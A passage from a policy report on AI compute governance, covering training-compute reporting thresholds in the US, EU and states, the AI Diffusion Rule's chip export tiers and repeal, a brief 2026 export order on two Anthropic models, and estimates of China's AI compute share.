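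BIS began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing such models, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would report every quarter on covered activities planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions. BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the proposal raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS asked for comments on the two technical thresholds, the quarterly schedule and the handling of sensitive data, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

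BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the federal reporting duty. A month later xAI released Grok-3, the first publicly known model that Epoch AI estimates crossed the duty's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in training. BIS may already have learned about some runs in progress from its survey.

### Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

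California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and operators of large clusters to check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. It came closer than any other American bill to combining Muehlhauser's ideas with the domestic half of Egan and Heim's scheme. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence while smaller ones became just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but imposes much milder duties.

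New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes two levels of duty. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Muehlhauser suggested many should be. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In November the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

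| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models; clusters of 10^20 per second | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 per second | Quarterly reports | Never finished |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
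| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations | Safety plans, shutdown ability, customer checks | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, plus registration | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has passed the third such state law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls this approach the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

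The United States still had no general federal law on private AI systems in early November 2026, according to a Chinese-language report, 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. According to the same report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against New York's bill for a year, then backed the law a month after the governor signed it.

### How many models exceed each threshold

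By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out that another 22 had reached that threshold. The 33 came from American, Chinese, French, Saudi and other developers. The oldest, GPT-4, was little more than two years old.

Far fewer models had passed 10^26 FLOP. The same list put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, but that estimate came from test scores, and the true figure could be above the threshold if the estimate was off by the average error.

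No full count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP exists for December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its median projection for the start of 2030 was more than 200.

The figure of 30 may be too high, because the projection assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, the largest run would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by early 2026, but Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Secrecy could explain some of the gap, since developers now publish less about their training. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers were also spending heavily on experiments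 to find more efficient training methods before committing to another huge run.

### Does compute track capability?

Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores are usually within a factor of 2.2, which is evidence that compute and capability are linked. But Epoch AI had to calibrate its method on models that used compute about as efficiently as those it was estimating, and did not apply it to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Compute is therefore a fair guide to capability among models of the same kind and period, but a much worse one across years or training methods.

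Sara Hooker made the fullest case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She led the research lab of the AI company Cohere at the time and had been one of the 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*. She argued that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also thought the rules were too unclear about which operations count, so developers could exploit the gaps.

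Her best-known evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. This comparison overstates the problem for compute thresholds, because Meta trained the small model on far more data. By the formula above, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold error still matters, since the American and European thresholds are only a factor of ten apart.

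*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, cites estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, which weakens any fixed threshold. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 using about 17 times less compute, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. The nine-month estimate comes from older models and could be wrong for recent ones, but even at half that pace, matching the 2023 model would now take only a quarter of its original compute.

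Developers can also get below a threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student could be nearly as capable as the teacher while taking less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU partly addresses this, because the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on benchmarks and other evidence.

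CNAS (2023) noted that anyone with a copy of a model could remove its safeguards with a few hundred dollars' worth of training. A threshold for new training runs would not cover such changes to existing models.

The biggest change since 2023 is in the training that follows pre-training, the initial run on a huge quantity of data. Much of this later training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised regulators to count only pre-training, because later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most 14 percent for any large model they knew of. That advice quickly became outdated. xAI's presentation at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. The EU had already said that fine-tuning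 and generating synthetic data should count towards its threshold, and California's law includes reinforcement learning.

Counting every stage of training still leaves out the compute spent when people use the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it if the user let it compute for much longer on each problem. This effect has limits, since a model like GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much compute. Adding run-time compute to the threshold would be difficult, because the same model would then be above or below it depending on how someone used it. Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 for pre-training and adding a smaller one for some other systems.

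Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but, according to Transformer, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. So by 2025, the ranking of leading models by compute no longer closely matched their ranking by ability.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They describe compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the two are linked only through a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. They defend the threshold as an initial filter that picks out a few models for closer study, with safeguards then decided by testing what those models can do. The EU uses a similar filter for online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million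 monthly users in the Union.

The best argument for compute thresholds is that the alternatives come too late. Regulators can test a model's abilities only after its developer has trained at least part of it, and can count its users only after release. A developer can easily calculate a training run's compute in advance, and a cloud company can check the figure independently.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, even if smaller models acquire them later. The history of reasoning models fits this fairly well. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and Epoch AI believes that its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 model, which uses about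 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3's pre-training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

A regulator with a reporting threshold of 10^25 would have had a good chance of anticipating this kind of model, but only a few months before a developer below the threshold also had one. That may be enough time to warn people and prepare defences, but it would not stop the ability from spreading.

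### Whether regulators updated the numbers

Both sides of the debate expected thresholds to change. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that would fall automatically. Hooker proposed setting the threshold each year at a percentile of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile would keep up with the industry but would select the same share of models every year, whether or not they were dangerous. Heim and Koessler wanted regular reviews that could raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless, or a growing burden on small developers, would be a reason to raise it.

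Governments have mostly kept their original numbers. New York's law uses the same 10^26 threshold that Anderljung and colleagues offered as an example in July 2023. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, but there is no public sign that it has done so. BIS changed only one figure, the network speed for clusters, in a rule that never took effect. California's law requires a state department to review the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

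A fixed threshold can be too high to catch efficient models like R1 and still become too low as ordinary commercial models pass it. If Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is right, regulators will have more than 200 models above 10^26 to consider by then, many of them far behind the best.

Lawmakers also added a revenue test. In New York, the $500 million test spares small companies the heaviest duties, which a compute threshold alone will do less reliably as chips get cheaper. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no product to sell would not have to register, though it would still have to report incidents.

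### Reporting and licensing

Reporting requirements failed at the federal level, but they are in force in the EU and California and will take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. The adopted rules differ from the proposals in how much advance notice they give officials. Biden's order would have given the government advance notice of training runs, as the EU's notification duty still can. New York's published duties cover finished models, companies' general safety plans and incidents, which gives the public more information than the order did but gives officials less warning.

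It is too early to judge whether the reports have made anyone safer. The EU's duties have applied for sixteen months and California's for eleven, and New York's confidentiality rule will make it hard for outsiders to assess the results there. The reasoning behind reporting has held up reasonably well, since compute still separates a few dozen leading models from thousands of others. Including a harmless model by mistake also does fairly little harm, because the company mainly has to do some paperwork.

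No government in the United States or the EU has adopted a licence for training frontier models or assembling large clusters. This was a defeat for Muehlhauser's proposal. It was less clearly a defeat for Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted licences only if milder rules proved inadequate, because most of those rules are too new to have failed.

The evidence on compute since 2023 weakens the case for a licence based on compute alone much more than the case for reporting. Such a licence would delay harmless models above the threshold and miss dangerous ones below it. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would have had to be below about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover R1, and would then also have covered Falcon 180B, a model that Llama-3 8B could beat. A workable licensing system would probably need to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to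 decide which need permission.

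## The AI Diffusion Rule and its reversal

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the closest the US government came to licensing frontier training, though it dealt with data centres abroad. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies, and limited how many most countries could buy. Companies could get higher limits if they met American security standards at their data centres and agreed not to train the largest models outside a group of 19 countries. BIS also put the weights of some models under export control for the first time.

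Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Earlier controls on AI chips mostly blocked sales to particular buyers, but a country that dominates the supply can also attach conditions to sales. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, proposed this in a Financial Times interview in September 2023. He wanted the US government to let Nvidia sell only to buyers who accepted at least the safety commitments that leading AI companies, including Inflection, had made to the White House that July. This would have extended American safety standards to anyone who wanted the best chips, without a treaty.

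Muehlhauser proposed export controls on finished models rather than chips. His suggested threshold of $1 billion of compute came to about 10^27 FLOP at the prices Anderljung and colleagues used. He also wanted some limits on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation.

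Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to become important in AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought US policymakers were only beginning to work out what to share with them. According to Programmable Mutter, Washington was pressing both countries to remove Chinese technology from their data centres in return for chips, and the Diffusion Rule loosely extended that bargain to most of the world. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) likewise described compute as the rule's leverage for shaping the spread of AI.

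### Three tiers of countries

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and eleven other European countries. Companies based there could buy as many chips as they liked for use within the tier, once they certified that they would follow the rules. The bottom tier covered countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would by default deny licences for exports to them.

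Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen. The tier also included Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members that had strongly supported American security policy. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper, Harithas (2025) suspected that BIS was also unofficially judging whether a country's own export controls were strict enough to stop chips from leaking to China.

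BIS would review licences for a middle-tier country with a presumption of approval until the country's total reached a cap of 790 million TPP, and refuse them after that. The cap was a single total for 2025 through 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that weaker chips such as the H20 did not count towards it.

### What a middle-tier country could have bought

Malaysia is a useful example, since so many companies were building data centres there. Its cap in H100s would have been

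790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Malaysia could have had far more chips than that. A government could get its cap doubled by giving Washington security assurances, small orders needed no licence, and a company could apply to become a "validated end user" with its own allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these companies' chips would not have counted against the country's cap.

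| Route | Limit | In H100s | Counts towards the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP per country | 49,900 | Yes |
| The same, with government assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP per country | Up to 99,800 | Yes |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,699 | No |
| Validated company from the middle tier | 5,064 million TPP per country by 2027 | 320,000 | No |
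| Validated company from the top tier | 7 percent of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company | No |

Without giving any assurances, Malaysia could have had about 510,000 H100s by the end of 2027: 49,900 under the country cap, 320,000 through one validated Malaysian company, and 140,000 from one American cloud company that had the equivalent of 2 million H100s and placed its full 7 percent there. That is ten times the country cap, and other validated companies could have added more. But it is only about a fifth of what the data centres under construction in Malaysia in early 2025 could have held.

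The cap therefore worked more as a reason for large buyers to seek validation, which would let BIS inspect them, than as a limit on a country's AI industry. Companies from top-tier countries also had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in those countries, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

Harithas argued that the cap would tighten as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to 22,000 B200s or 13,200 of the newer GB300s. This overstates the problem, since the smaller number of chips would do the same amount of computing. But a middle-tier country would still have fallen behind, because everyone else's computing power was growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 alone, and the three-year cap is about 0.2 percent of that.

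According to Harithas, the rule was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10^26 FLOP. The cap alone could not have done that, because 49,900 H100s in one cluster, running at 30 percent of top speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 78 days.

Small orders were the weakest part of the scheme. Thirty shell companies buying 1,699 H100s each could have imported more chips in one year than a country's cap allowed in three. BIS required buyers to sign a certificate and sellers to give notice of shipments of about 200 H100s or more, but a smuggler willing to set up shell companies would also be willing to sign a false certificate.

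### Security conditions and model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set conditions for validation that included much of what researchers had proposed in 2023. Companies had to report their chip inventories twice a year, a limited version of the registry that Fist and Grunewald wanted. Middle-tier applicants had to list their customers and show how they could prove that chips had stayed in the country. BIS gave the example of measuring signal delay to nearby secure servers, the location check that Congress was still debating in December 2026.

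Other conditions barred windows in server rooms. Companies also had to vet employees for past work with Chinese government bodies and stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment.

BIS also required companies to restrict a connection to a narrow, well-defined API if an intruder could use it to copy controlled model weights from their systems within six months. For example, a model with 405 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 810 gigabytes. Copying it in six months requires a steady 51 kilobytes per second, so any faster connection would have needed the restriction.

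An American regulation now contained Suleyman's mechanism, but with different standards. Its conditions dealt mostly with theft, diversion and Chinese influence, though a validated company also had to promise not to help with censorship or unlawful surveillance. Unlike the White House commitments, the rule did not require the company to test its models for dangerous abilities.

The separate control on weights applied to closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. BIS would by default refuse exports of these weights to companies from outside the top tier. It also claimed authority over models trained abroad on American chips. Customers outside the embargoed countries could still use a controlled model through an API, although Muehlhauser would have restricted this access.

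No publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations when BIS released the rule, and the threshold was designed to rise. BIS exempted any closed model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best published model. If Chinese developers kept publishing strong models, this clause would have freed more closed models from control. The exemption was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download one that is just as good, but it meant the control could last only as long as closed models stayed well ahead. The rule did not control published weights, even those of models trained on American chips. Harithas thought this gave middle-tier countries a reason to publish their own models, and that China, as the most prolific publisher, would gain from it.

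### The objections

Nvidia called the rule "misguided" on the day of its release and argued that it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers. Two European commissioners objected that it limited sales to some EU members, since only ten of the 27 were in the top tier. The Gulf states stood to lose even more, because they were planning data centres far larger than their caps allowed.

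Microsoft could have met the security conditions more easily than most companies, yet it also asked for changes. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to keep the security standards and drop the numerical limits. However, the limits gave buyers a reason to accept the standards. Without the limits, a data centre would have needed some other reason to remove its Chinese equipment.

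Harithas expected the lasting damage to come from resentment. Few countries would switch to Chinese chips at once, because Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. But a group of middle-tier countries might slowly build an AI industry that depended less on Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought instead that validation would give middle-tier companies a reason to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones.

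This argument remains unsettled because the rule was never enforced. Some of the drift that Harithas feared happened anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. The unenforced caps can't explain that, although fear of future controls might have contributed. A simpler explanation is that Qwen is good and free to download.

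### The announcement of May 2025

The Commerce Department said it dropped the rule mainly because the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The department also called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

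BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. In one, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had developed them in breach of those controls. The other two covered training Chinese AI models on American chips and the signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. The documents describe what BIS considers risky, but they don't set caps or security standards or require inventory reports.

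Critics of the reversal could soon point to the smuggling cases. The servers in the Supermicro case had the computing power of about 141,000 H100s and reportedly went to one little-known company in Bangkok. The rule would have capped Thailand at 49,900 over three years. Much of that trade took place before anyone had to comply with the rule, so the rule could not have prevented all of it. But under the rule, a buyer that size would have had to seek validation and report its chips to BIS, or divide its orders among many companies.

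The administration had promised a replacement rule. BIS sent the White House a final rule for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May, GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

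This left exporters unsure for 18 months which parts of the rule the government would still enforce. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that BIS had to clarify, also in May 2026, that companies headquartered in China still needed licences wherever they operated.

### The Gulf deals

President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the May 2025 announcement. During that trip, the United States and the UAE announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If those were GB300s, each year's imports would have been 38 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap.

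The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to receive up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each allotment was 2.7 times the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a country, but the rule would have allowed a validated company about 26,000 GB300s in one country by the end of 2025 and 45,000 by the middle of 2026. At least at first, the Gulf companies got roughly what the rule would have allowed them if they had been validated.

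The larger change was that Washington went from publishing one set of conditions for everyone, under the Diffusion Rule, to negotiating terms with individual governments, as it did in the Gulf. A negotiated deal can suit a particular country better, and it avoids publicly ranking countries such as Poland below other allies. But outsiders cannot easily check whether its security conditions are as strict as the old ones, and a government that wants an investment or a diplomatic success has a reason to relax them.

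The administration still wanted to use exports to spread American rules. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which aims to have American standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide (White House, 2025). Between April and June 2026, companies could propose packages of chips, models and software for government support under the resulting programme (Federal Register, 2026). Foreign buyers would adopt American standards because the standards came with an attractive product. This works best for technical standards that customers want anyway, and less well for inspections or limits on training, which they would rather avoid.

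### The order on Anthropic's models

A year after abandoning the weight control, the Trump administration imposed a much harsher restriction on two models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that the ban applied "whether inside or outside the United States". Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered Anthropic's noncitizen employees.

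Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A second letter, dated 30 June, ended the restrictions. Under that letter, a licence is "no longer required" to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including for "deemed" exports, meaning access by foreigners inside the United States (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce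 acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

This was the first time the US government had applied export controls to an AI model in practice. The controls went further than the Diffusion Rule, which controlled copies of the weights but let foreigners use a model through an API. The rule also exempted the regular foreign staff of companies based in top-tier countries. Muehlhauser's proposal to restrict API access was closer to these controls, though he asked only for restrictions "in some ways".

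The episode exposed a practical problem with his idea. A developer can keep a file of weights from leaving the country, but it must know who each user is to limit an online service by nationality. That would require identity checks much like those Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers, but for far more people. The order gave the government quick leverage, since Anthropic made security commitments within weeks. There is no public evidence of whether it prevented any attacks.

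Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order did lasting damage to trust in American AI. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and promoted it as free of borders, and that a Japanese lab advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". Z.ai could not have developed a model overnight, so the order at most affected the timing and marketing of the release. Still, customers had just seen access cut off, and rivals evidently expected them to care about losing it.

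### What the November 2026 rule kept and added

The rule that limited remote access also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the tiers' licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Commerce could still issue another order like the one in June, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it add items to its control list and require licences for them.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's extension of the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips bound for any destination. The new licences depend on that extension, because a chip can be shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

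BIS restored the older licence requirements for China, the Middle East and other regions, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in those five countries without a licence, though the seller must report the transaction. American cloud companies that were building there are therefore exempt from the licence requirement, without having to meet the security standards that the Diffusion Rule would have imposed in exchange.

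The Commerce Department issued the rule under pressure. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, linked the rule to reports that the department had ignored smuggling, and noted that the rule came out as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. If the new licences were partly a bargaining move, a later agreement with Beijing could weaken them.

| Part of the Diffusion Rule | Related proposal from 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
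|---|---|---|
| Worldwide chip licensing | Suleyman's conditions on chip sales | Licences for high-risk regions and five more countries |
| Caps on countries and companies | None | Repealed |
| Security standards for foreign data centres | Muehlhauser's information security rules | No general rule; conditions in individual deals |
| Inventory reports and location checks | Fist and Grunewald's registry | No general rule; Chip Security Act pending |
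| Limits on training for foreign customers | Egan and Heim's customer checks | Licences for data centres that serve large Chinese customers |
| Control of closed model weights | Muehlhauser's software export controls | Repealed after a brief order against two models |

Keeping computing power from China is the part of the original aim that has returned. The new rule is stricter than the old one on remote access in some ways, since a data centre can need a licence at a capacity of only about 758 H100s, regardless of the model being trained. The larger plan to decide how much computing power every other country could have, and how securely it must store its models, has not returned.

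### Reasoning and political durability

In January 2025 Programmable Mutter identified five bets the Biden administration was making with the rule: that advanced chips were essential to the best AI, that vastly more capable AI was close, that export controls could be made to work, that BIS could run such a large system, and that the next president would keep it. The next president did not keep the rule, so BIS never got to show whether it could run the system.

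The reversal is little evidence about whether chips would leak through third countries. The people who wrote the rule thought they would, and the smuggling and rental figures for 2025 support that view. The Trump administration's actions also support it, since it repealed the rule but then required licences for five of the same middle-tier countries. Because the administration disliked the policy, its decision to copy part of it is better evidence for the reasoning than agreement from the people who wrote it would be.

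The case for worldwide caps is weaker. Diversion was a serious problem in some countries, but the rule restricted almost every country, so Switzerland and Poland had the same grievance as Malaysia. BIS could have started with the riskiest countries, as it did 22 months later. The failure was partly one of reasoning as well as politics, because the strength of the objections was foreseeable and a plan to lead a worldwide system requires the consent of allies.

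The Biden administration also made the rule easier to reverse by acting so late. The next president could stop enforcing the regulation with a press release, and there were four months between publication and compliance. No company had yet organised its business around the new system, so few had much to lose from its end. If BIS had issued the same rule in 2023, validated companies might have defended it, since they would have spent money to meet its standards and would not have wanted competitors to avoid the cost.

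Suleyman's proposal is the least tested. The Gulf deals suggest that buyers will accept conditions to get chips, at least while Nvidia has no real rival. But American officials have used such conditions to protect chips and keep out Chinese equipment, and no government is known to have required safety testing as a condition of buying chips.

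## Did the controls hold back Chinese AI?

US controls on chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power are all based on the assumption that less compute will slow China's progress at the frontier of AI. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), US officials in 2022 had been following research on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve when trained with more compute. If that tendency continued, a country without the best chips would fall behind.

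This expectation combines two claims: that the controls would leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have had, and that Chinese models would be worse as a result. The evidence is good for the claim about compute but, so far, much weaker for the claim about models.

### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. It counted Huawei's chips and legal imports from Nvidia and AMD, but not smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers or chips rented abroad. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that, since 2022, about 10 percent of chips had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's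 total for China of 2.8 million H100 equivalents includes rented chips, and is 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide.

Adding up ChinaTalk's categories one at a time comes close to all three figures:

| Chips added | H100e | Running total as a share of 20 million | Closest published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 2.3 percent | |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 5.8 percent | Epoch AI, owned by Chinese companies: just over 5 percent |
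| Other Chinese makers | 203,000 | 6.8 percent | |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 9.1 percent | Epoch AI, located in China: about 10 percent |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 14.2 percent | ChinaTalk, available to Chinese companies |

ChinaTalk's range is wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, or 9 to 24 percent of the world's total. A colleague there checked the figure separately by estimating how much work China's AI systems do. In ChinaTalk's second estimate, running models for users keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The calculation assumes that chips set aside for this are busy 55 percent of the time, adds 128,000 H100e for training, and assumes that only a fifth of China's chips are in use at any moment:

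(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the assumed share of chips in use is largely a guess. If the share were 10 percent, the total would be 5.6 million chips, and if it were 30 percent, the total would be 1.9 million.

The share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies own has fallen, according to Epoch AI. The share held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone has about a quarter of the total, several times as much as all Chinese companies own. Nobody has published a comparable series that includes smuggled and rented chips, so the share that Chinese companies can use may have fallen less, or not at all.

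Some of this gap would exist without the controls, because Chinese AI companies have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists both limited capital and export controls as reasons Chinese labs are short of compute. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, though. Chinese buyers paid three times the previous year's price for H200 servers in 2026, and ordered millions of workstation cards not meant for data centres. Smuggled and rented chips also make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total, which suggests that demand well exceeded what China could make or legally buy.

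A leading Chinese lab needs large, reliable clusters of good chips, so it can be short of compute while poorly run data centres elsewhere in the country stand idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused, and suggests that state-owned companies bought many of them for political reasons and managed them badly.

### How far behind Chinese models are

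Comparing models is harder than counting chips, because developers report different tests and the tests vary in difficulty. Several evaluators use a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives every model an ability score and every question a difficulty score, and chooses the scores that best explain which questions each model answered correctly:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

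The lag is then the time since an American model first reached the ability of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI applies a version of this method to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

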